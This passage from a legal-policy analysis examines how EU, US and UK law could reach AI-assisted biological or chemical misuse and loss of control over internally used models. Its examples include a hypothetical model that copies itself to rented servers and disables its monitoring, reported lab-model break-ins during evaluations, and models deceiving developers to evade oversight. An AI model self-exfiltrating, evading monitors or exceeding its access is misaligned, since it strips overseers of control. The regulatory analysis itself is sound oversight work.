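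An amendment would also have to address Article 2(6), which excludes models that developers build and put into service solely for scientific research. ESM3 probably does not qualify for this exclusion, because EvolutionaryScale also licenses it commercially. A university's protein model might qualify even if it were more dangerous than ESM3.

### Why the misuser is harder to reach than the provider

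The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a private individual who uses a chatbot to plan a poisoning has no duties under the act. Stopping or punishing that person falls to criminal law, where the EU's powers are narrower.

Article 83(1) TFEU, the basis of the computer-crime directive, covers only listed crimes: terrorism, human trafficking and sexual exploitation, drug trafficking, arms trafficking, money laundering, corruption, counterfeiting of means of payment, computer crime and organised crime. The Council can add to the list only unanimously and with the European Parliament's consent. It added violations of EU sanctions in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but a 2021 proposal to add hate speech and hate crime stalled.

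The existing list already covers much catastrophic misuse. A 2017 directive on terrorism requires member states to punish researching, making or using biological or chemical weapons if the offender aims to seriously intimidate a population, coerce a government or destabilise a country. This applies whether or not the offender used AI. But a man who tried to infect his former colleagues purely out of revenge might have none of those aims. National law would still punish him, and every EU member state belongs to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which requires its parties to prohibit biological weapons.

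The computer-crime directive also covers people who intentionally supply hacking tools, but the tool must be designed or adapted primarily for such offences, which a general-purpose model is not. The directive would much more clearly cover a criminal who retrained a model specifically to break into banks and sold it to other criminals.

Article 83(2) also lets the EU require criminal penalties in areas it has already harmonised, if they are essential for making its policy effective. The EU used this power for market abuse in 2014 and for environmental crime in 2024. If it passed common rules on who may use dangerous biological models, it might be able to make member states punish people who used a false identity to get access. Any participating government that thought the proposal threatened fundamental aspects of its criminal justice system could suspend the negotiations, though at least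 nine willing states could eventually go ahead without it.

EU criminal law also depends on national authorities. Europol, the EU's police agency, can share intelligence but cannot arrest anyone. National security stays with the member states. If Dutch intelligence officers discovered that a group was asking a model about toxins, Dutch authorities would decide whether to monitor the group or arrest its members. The AI Office could ask the provider why its safeguards had failed, but it could not monitor the suspects.

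### The proposed European Biotech Act

A person with a dangerous design still needs physical materials, such as synthetic DNA. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a proposed regulation, would place duties on their suppliers. Sellers of "biotechnology products of concern" would have to check each new customer's identity, affiliation and intended use, and supply only those with a legitimate need. They would also have to refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours. Warning signs could include a request to deliver to a home address or to pay cash for an expensive product. Benchtop machines that make DNA would need a built-in mechanism to screen for dangerous sequences.

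The proposal is based on three treaty articles. Article 168(4) TFEU concerns public health, particularly the safety of medicines and substances of human origin. Article 173(3) allows support for industry but rules out harmonisation. The biosecurity rules depend mainly on Article 114. The European Commission argues that member states have different screening requirements, or none, so companies that screen carefully face costs that less careful competitors avoid.

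This is a recognisable internal-market argument. Companies sell synthetic DNA across borders, and a buyer refused by a German supplier could try one in a country without screening rules. A Council of the EU (2026) paper calls the proposal "explicitly multisectoral" and includes security among its subjects, so a challenger might argue that the biosecurity rules are really security policy. But the Czech government lost when it made much the same argument about firearms.

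A 2019 regulation on explosives precursors, the chemicals that people can turn into homemade bombs, is an even closer precedent and also rests on Article 114. It prohibits members of the general public from possessing or using certain chemicals, with some exceptions under national licences, and requires businesses to report suspicious transactions. Market law can therefore restrict what a potential attacker may buy and keep at home, although member states still set the penalties.

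The Biotech Act would do much less about AI models. An advisory group of up to 25 experts would monitor models used in biology. If a model outside the AI Act posed a "biological systemic risk", the group could alert the Commission and member states, which would then have to take "appropriate measures". But the provisions on these alerts do not require developers to test their models, and they give no one a specific power to block a model. If the group issued an alert about a successor to ESM3, the Commission might have to propose another law before it could stop the model's release. Lawmakers could fix this by adding developer duties to the proposal, and Article 114 would probably support such duties for models that companies supply to others.

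The proposal also exempts supplies within an organisation from customer checks. A laboratory would have to check an outside researcher before supplying a dangerous sequence, but would not have to check its own employees. This avoids paperwork whenever colleagues share material. The checks would therefore not catch a disloyal employee, although the proposal would still require anyone who used the material to have a legitimate need.

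Health ministers held their first policy debate on the regulation on 16 June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. The Commission had published the regulation without an impact assessment, citing political urgency. This omission is unlikely to invalidate the regulation, since the Court accepted the same omission in the firearms case.

### A poisoned doorknob and the federal chemical-weapons law

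*Bond v. United States* (2014) is the main warning for anyone drafting a US federal offence of misusing AI. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her closest friend, Myrlinda Haynes, pregnant. She stole an arsenic-based chemical from her employer and ordered another online. Over several months, she went to Haynes's home at least 24 times and spread the chemicals on the car door, mailbox and front doorknob.

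The chemicals could kill in large enough doses, but Bond apparently hoped only to give Haynes a painful rash. Haynes noticed them nearly every time, and her only injury was a minor burn on her thumb. The local police took no action and eventually told her to call the post office. Postal inspectors installed cameras and filmed Bond taking mail and putting one of the chemicals in the exhaust of Haynes's car.

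Federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and using a chemical weapon. The second charge came under a 1998 law Congress passed to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless someone has it for a peaceful purpose. Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and was sentenced to six years in prison. She argued that Congress had no power to punish a purely local assault.

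All nine justices agreed that the chemical-weapons conviction could not stand. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question by deciding that the law did not cover Bond's conduct. Punishing local crime is traditionally the states' job, so the Court looked for a clear indication that Congress had meant to take over such cases and found none. Roberts pointed out that, on the government's reading, a parent who poisoned a child's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would have used a chemical weapon.

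Justice Scalia thought the law plainly covered Bond and was unconstitutional as applied to her. In his view, a treaty could not give Congress a power it otherwise lacked, and *Missouri v. Holland*, the case about migratory birds, was wrong on this point. Justice Thomas agreed, and Justice Alito also thought the treaty power did not support the conviction. The majority left *Missouri v. Holland* in place.

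### What *Bond* means for an AI misuse offence

If Congress made it a crime to use AI to injure anyone with a dangerous substance, prosecutors could charge a terrorist who made nerve gas with a model's help, but also a student who asked a chatbot which powder would irritate a rival's skin. A court that followed *Bond* would probably hold that the law didn't cover the student, but nobody could be sure which other cases it would exclude.

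Congress could avoid this problem by writing a narrower offence that lists specific pathogens and chemicals or requires an intent to cause mass casualties. The Court said in *Bond* that its decision would not stop federal prosecutions for terrorism or "acts with the potential to cause mass suffering". An offence limited to catastrophic misuse would therefore be legally much safer than one that covered every harmful use of AI.

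The US has ratified the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, so Congress could try to use the treaty power to create an offence involving those weapons. It would be unwise to rely on that power alone, because three justices in *Bond* wanted to limit it, and two of them, Thomas and Alito, were still on the Court in February 2026.

The commerce power is a better foundation, though *Bond* did not test it because the government had given up that argument in the lower courts. An offence that required the use of an online model, or of a computer that had crossed state lines, would have the kind of link to commerce that courts usually accept. Prosecutors could still lose if Congress had not made clear that it wanted to punish local conduct, because the rule in *Bond* concerns how courts read federal criminal laws.

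Congress may not need a new offence for the worst cases. Federal law already prohibits developing, or attempting to develop, a biological agent for use as a weapon, with or without AI. Another law prohibits teaching someone to make a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. A company whose chatbot accidentally gave a stranger such instructions would lack that intent. Congress would need to impose a regulatory duty, such as the test rule, to make the company take precautions.

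Congress could also regulate suppliers of synthetic DNA, as the EU proposes. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes how US screening policy has moved from voluntary industry practice towards executive and legislative action, with bipartisan and industry support. *Bond* would be little obstacle, because a duty on companies that sell DNA regulates trade and does not make a local quarrel a federal crime. Hopkins also suggests using federal procurement rules to encourage screening, and expects foreign suppliers to adopt it for access to the US market. The main obstacle is still congressional gridlock.

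### Criminal and security law in the UK

The UK's weapons laws apply without any link to a market or a treaty. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it an offence to develop or keep a biological agent of a type and in a quantity that has no peaceful justification, and the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 covers chemical weapons. Both allow life sentences. Even before anyone develops a weapon, the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, without a reasonable excuse, information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a saved chatbot conversation about making a bomb.

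The Computer Misuse Act 1990 allows a life sentence for an unauthorised act on a computer that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare or national security. The attacker must intend that damage or be reckless about it. The Act also covers people who make or supply hacking tools, but only if they intend or believe that somebody will use the tools for an offence. That provision would rarely apply to the developer of a general-purpose model.

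Some UK security law applies before anyone has done or planned any harm. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, laboratories must notify the government before they keep or use certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. The police can then require better security, and the home secretary can order a laboratory to dispose of the material. These duties apply even if the laboratory never sells anything, but they don't cover an AI model that could help someone make the same pathogens or toxins.

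Parliament has already criminalised some AI tools directly. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it an offence to possess software made or adapted to produce images of child sexual abuse. Parliament could write a similar offence for models adapted to design biological weapons. An offence covering models like ESM3 would be much harder to define, because the same ability that might help a poisoner also helps a chemist design a useful enzyme.

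## Whether these powers reach loss of control

An AI model can escape human control before its developer has sold it to anyone. The model in the opening example, which copied itself to rented servers and disabled its monitoring software, had never been supplied to a customer. Market law usually applies only once a product is sold or supplied, which is early enough for most misuse but may be too late for loss of control.

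### AI that helps to build AI

Developers often use their best models internally before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it publicly, and cites an estimate that in early 2026 companies' best internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. One important internal use is designing and training the next model.

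The best evidence of how much this speeds up research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff. It estimated that Anthropic is improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

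The exact figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give between 1.1 and 2.9 times the earlier pace, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR did not find that Anthropic was losing control of its models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development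 amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

Rules that apply only once a model is released become less useful as research speeds up. If progress doubles in speed, an unreleased model two months ahead of public models is as far ahead in ability as one four months ahead used to be.

### Four arguments for covering internal use

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Pistillo examines four phrases in Article 2(1), which sets out whom the act covers. Suppose a developer in California has an office in Dublin and gives its staff a coding agent that it does not sell.

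The best argument relies on "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Letting the Dublin engineers use the agent seems to fit, even though nobody pays for it and the developer is American. The company could object that "supply" normally involves two parties, but if it always did, the words "own use" would have hardly any meaning.

Pistillo also considers whether the company has placed the agent on the market. The act defines this to include supplying a system for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity", and another EU law, on deforestation, uses that phrase to cover a trader's use of goods in its own business. This argument is much weaker. Pistillo admits that it strains the ordinary meaning of the words and would leave little difference between placing on the market and putting into service. Under the Commission's Blue Guide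 to EU product law, which Pistillo cites on commercial activity, making a product for one's own use generally does not count as placing it on the market.

The act separately covers deployers in the EU. The company's Irish subsidiary would probably be one, wherever its parent had built the agent.

The fourth argument could apply even if nobody in Dublin had access to the agent. The act covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use their system's output inside the EU. If the agent designed a better training method in California and the Dublin office adopted it, the act might therefore apply. But Recital 22 refers to output "intended to be used in the Union", so a model would not come under the act merely because it copied itself to a server in Frankfurt.

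Even if a court accepted all four arguments, the company might have to do little. A coding agent is not on the high-risk list, so few of the act's duties for systems would apply to it. The duties to test for and reduce systemic risks apply to providers of general-purpose models, so Pistillo needs a further argument to connect the agent to the model inside it.

### Why a model is harder to cover than a system

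Article 2(1) covers AI systems that a company places on the market or puts into service, but general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. The definition of these models also excludes those used for research and prototyping before that point. On a plain reading, a model that never leaves its developer is outside the act. Henry Papadatos takes this view in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) and calls the result a crucial gap for loss of control.

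Pistillo's answer starts from how companies use models in practice. To work as a coding agent, a model needs software that lets it read files, run programs and perhaps use the internet. Adding that software creates an AI system. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The company could therefore take on the duties for the model too when it gives the agent to its Dublin office.

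Under Recital 97, the duties for models should not apply to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this exception only in a footnote. The company might argue that its engineers could have written the same code themselves, so the agent was not essential to anything it sold. However, under the same recital, models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. This suggests that the exception was not meant for the most capable models, which matter most for loss of control.

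The Commission's 2025 guidelines partly support Pistillo. They count using a model for internal processes as placing it on the market, but only if those processes are essential to providing a product or service to others or affect people's rights in the EU. An agent that writes most of the training code for a company's next commercial model would arguably meet this condition.

Pistillo also argues that it would be strange for the act to cover weak internal systems but exempt the most powerful models. That is true, but lawmakers do sometimes leave strange gaps. The main problem with the argument is that it depends on a recital, which cannot extend the act beyond its binding articles. Lawmakers may have deliberately left "putting into service" out of the rule on models, and no court has decided whether they did. Pistillo's reading is reasonable for a highly capable model that staff in the EU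 use every day, but a company could probably find lawyers to contest it.

### The exclusion for scientific research

Article 2(6) excludes systems and models "specifically developed" and put to use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. An AI company could argue that making better AI is scientific research, and that an agent that does nothing else is therefore exempt.

Pistillo replies that the words "specifically" and "sole" make the exclusion narrow. A model that both runs experiments and drafts contracts has more than one purpose. Recital 25 also separates scientific research from product-oriented research, which the act covers once a company puts the system into service, and most research at a leading AI company is meant to improve something it sells.

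Pistillo bases the boundary between science and product development on a similar one in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, whereas product research can include scaling up production in a factory. By analogy, training a small model to be deceptive to see whether safety training removes the deception would be scientific research. Using an agent to get more work out of the company's AI chips would be product development.

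The analogy to REACH works better for purpose than for scale. Nobody knows what the AI equivalent of a tonne is, and Pistillo concedes that some scientific research, such as the work at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, is enormous in scale. The GDPR's concept of scientific research is also much broader and includes privately funded research and technological development. If the Court of Justice borrowed that concept instead of REACH's, more internal AI research might be exempt, although a company would still have to show that research was the system's only purpose.

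Companies might be able to exploit the research exclusion because it covers AI systems *or* AI models made only for scientific research. A developer could build a general-purpose model into a system designed solely to run scientific experiments, and the system might be exempt even though the model was not made for research alone. Pistillo leaves this question open. If the system were exempt, it would be hard to use Recital 97 to bring the model under the act, because the recital depends on the act recognising the system as put into service.

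### The exclusion for work before release

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before a company places a system or model on the market or puts it into service. It concerns work on a model, such as training it, whereas Article 2(6) concerns research done with a model, such as asking it to design experiments.

Pistillo reads the Article 2(8) exclusion as ending when staff start using the model for their jobs, because internal use counts as putting a system into service. On this reading, a developer could not keep the exclusion for years by calling a model a prototype while hundreds of employees relied on it. But Pistillo accepts that it is unclear exactly which activities the exclusion covers before then.

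Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes testing before a model is placed on the market or put into service, which leaves a dangerous period uncovered. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's production systems during an internal evaluation, as Pană (2026) reported in *Modele AI de la OpenAI au compromis, în timpul unei evaluări interne*. The exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. A company that deliberately ran an experimental agent on real websites might be conducting such a trial, but a company whose model broke out of a sealed test would have a good argument that it was not.

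### What the act and the Code require

If the act covers a model with systemic risk, its provider has to consider loss of control. Recital 110 refers to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and to models that copy themselves or train other models. Article 55 requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, as well as from releasing or using it.

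The safety chapter of the Code of Practice, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines loss of control as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Signatories must consider whether a model could evade oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

Some of these duties begin well before release. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as whenever training has used a certain amount of computing power. They may continue to develop or use a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They must also keep a register of every device that stores an unreleased model's weights and set up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. In the example of the escaped model, such an alert might have warned staff while there was still only one copy to find.

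The most demanding duties are tied to release. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment, normally with independent evaluators, at least before they place a model on the market, and they must send the AI Office their report on the model by then. A company could use a model internally for six months without any outsider examining it and still meet both deadlines. If the company never released the model, neither deadline would apply.

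### Enforcing the rules against an unreleased model

The Commission has the most power over models on their way to the EU market. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the systemic-risk threshold, which can happen before training ends. Once the model is released, the AI Office can ask how the provider managed the risks during development, including during any internal use.

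A model that never reaches the market is much harder to regulate. The AI Office might learn that the model exists, because signatories' reports on their released models must describe how they plan to develop those models further, including with other AI models. But the Commission's strongest measures are to restrict, withdraw or recall a model that is already on the market. To make a company test an internal model, the Commission would have to rely on something like Pistillo's interpretation and defend it in court.

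If staff use the model only in California, even Pistillo's interpretation offers little help. The act defines putting into service as use in the EU, and the rule on output covers systems but does not mention models. The Commission could still put informal pressure on a company that wanted to keep selling its other products in Europe, but a company with no European business could ignore that pressure.

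The Commission has begun to test these limits. In October 2026 it disclosed that the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the Hugging Face break-in and an incident in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) fairly describes the requests as an enforcement test, but they do not prove that the Commission could order the companies to do anything. According to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), lawyers dispute whether the act covers the incidents at all.

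Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, thinks OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the act, but warns that future incidents may not have to be reported. OpenAI filed no formal report on a separate security incident known as RubyGems, and Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the act is also not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

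Stretching the act to cover internally used models would probably also prevent member states from adding their own safety tests, even if the Commission rarely enforced the EU rules against such models. EU lawmakers could avoid these problems by amending the act to cover internal use explicitly. Article 114 would probably support such an amendment, at least for commercial models.

### California's duty on internal use

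California's Senate Bill 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies once a developer has started training a model above the law's computing threshold, whether or not the model is sold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must explain in their published safety frameworks how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

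Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they have set. The office could therefore learn that a developer was worried about a model long before its release. Under the AI Act, EU officials would first have to establish that the same model counted as placed on the EU market.

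Developers must report some control failures even if nobody has been hurt. They must report a model that deceives them to get around monitoring if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The escaped model in the example might qualify, depending on how it disabled the monitoring software. An ordinary loss of control must be reported only if it causes death or injury, so some near misses may go unreported.

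The law is much weaker than the test rule. A developer chooses its own methods, needs no independent test and can keep using a model that alarms its staff, provided it follows its published framework. Penalties are limited to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. But California has shown that lawmakers can write a duty on internal use in fairly plain words. The state could impose that duty under its general power to protect public safety, without claiming that it would help trade. Courts have yet to decide how far states may regulate AI development.

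### The EU's flexibility clause

Article 352 TFEU, the flexibility clause, lets the EU act when action is necessary to achieve one of its objectives but the treaties have not provided the power to do so. The EU could use it to require safety tests for models that developers keep in-house, without having to show that the tests would remove an obstacle to trade.

The EU has used the flexibility clause for security before. It was the legal base for a 2008 directive on identifying and protecting critical infrastructure, such as power grids and pipelines that serve several countries. In 2022 lawmakers replaced that directive with a broader one based on Article 114. The change made political sense because an Article 114 law does not need every government's agreement. It also fits the case law, since the Court allows the EU to use the flexibility clause only when no other treaty article provides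 the necessary power. A law on commercial models would therefore belong under Article 114, and the flexibility clause would be most useful for models that Article 114 might not cover.

The law would still need to serve an EU objective. The obvious one is promoting peace and people's well-being, but the member states attached a declaration to the treaties that rules out using the clause for that objective alone. Lawmakers would have to add another, such as scientific and technological progress, and explain why unsafe internal models threatened it. They could not use the clause to create a general power over public safety, because the Court held in its 1996 opinion on the European Convention on Human Rights that the clause cannot widen the EU's powers beyond the general framework of the treaties.

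Such a law would also be politically difficult to pass, because every government in the Council has to agree and the European Parliament has to consent. Germany's representative may vote for it only after the German parliament has passed an act authorising the vote. A single government that hoped to attract AI laboratories could block the law or demand exemptions for them. Updating the test might be just as hard, unless the original law let the Commission change the technical details.

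### Emergency and civil-protection powers

The EU can act much faster in an economic emergency. Article 122 TFEU lets the Council adopt measures "appropriate to the economic situation" by qualified majority, without the European Parliament's approval. Governments used it in 2022 to reduce gas consumption after Russia cut supplies. If an escaped model disabled payment systems in several countries, the Council might use Article 122 to make companies share spare computing capacity so that shops and hospitals could keep working.

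Article 122 would be a poor basis for the test rule. It is meant for economic difficulties that call for solidarity between member states, and a permanent duty to test models before anything has gone wrong does not look like an emergency measure. Using the article also leaves out the European Parliament, which causes resentment. In 2025 the Parliament took the Council to court over its use of Article 122 for defence loans.

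Article 196 TFEU covers civil protection, including the prevention of man-made disasters. It would let the EU pay for joint exercises, train national response teams and, if a country asked, send specialists to help find and shut down copies of a model. However, the EU may only support what member states do, and may not harmonise their laws. It could therefore help the Dublin office after a model escaped, but could not use this power to require a test beforehand.

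Combining civil protection with the flexibility clause (Article 352) would not solve the problem. The clause forbids harmonisation where the treaties exclude it, so a safety test presented mainly as disaster prevention could be invalid. The drafters would have to base the law on another aim, even if everyone involved was concerned with preventing disasters.

### A separate treaty, as for nuclear energy

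In 1957 the founding members of what is now the EU signed a separate treaty for nuclear energy, which created the European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom. The treaty requires common standards to protect workers and the public from radiation. Euratom's inspectors can visit places that hold nuclear material to check that nobody has diverted it from its declared use. These standards and inspections apply whether or not anything is sold. A research reactor can be dangerous even if its owner never sells electricity, and so can an AI model that its owner never releases.

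Euratom also shows how powers under a treaty with a suitable purpose can expand. The treaty covers protection from radiation in much more detail than the design and operation of reactors. In 2002 the Court of Justice refused to separate the two artificially and held that Euratom had some power over the safety of nuclear installations. Lawmakers then used that power to adopt a 2009 directive that requires each member state to have a licensing system and a nuclear regulator that is independent in practice. They strengthened it in 2014, after the Fukushima accident in Japan.

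A treaty on advanced AI could similarly give a European body the right to inspect laboratories, test internal models and stop their use. These powers could apply whenever someone trains or runs a model above a certain capability, so it would not matter whether a coding agent in Dublin had entered the market. The treaty could also specify from the start how much of the work the body should do itself and how much it should leave to national regulators.

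Inspecting AI would be harder than inspecting uranium, because a model's weights fit on ordinary storage devices and anyone who has them can copy them in a few hours. Inspectors would probably have to monitor large data centres and computing chips as well as the models. They might also have no access to military work. The Court held in 2005 that the Euratom treaty does not cover military uses of nuclear energy, and governments would probably insist on a similar limit for AI.

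The main drawback is delay, because every participating state would have to negotiate, sign and ratify the treaty, and some might need a referendum. When Irish voters rejected the Lisbon Treaty in 2008, they delayed it for the whole EU until a second vote the following year. A new power can also go unused for a long time. The directive on nuclear safety came in 2009, more than fifty years after the Euratom treaty.

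A smaller group of countries could move faster by signing a treaty among themselves. They would have to avoid conflicts with the AI Act, which would be easiest for models that the act does not cover. The treaty would work only if the group included the countries where companies train and run the most capable models. Most of these are outside the EU, and a developer that disliked the inspections could move its computers to a country that had not signed.
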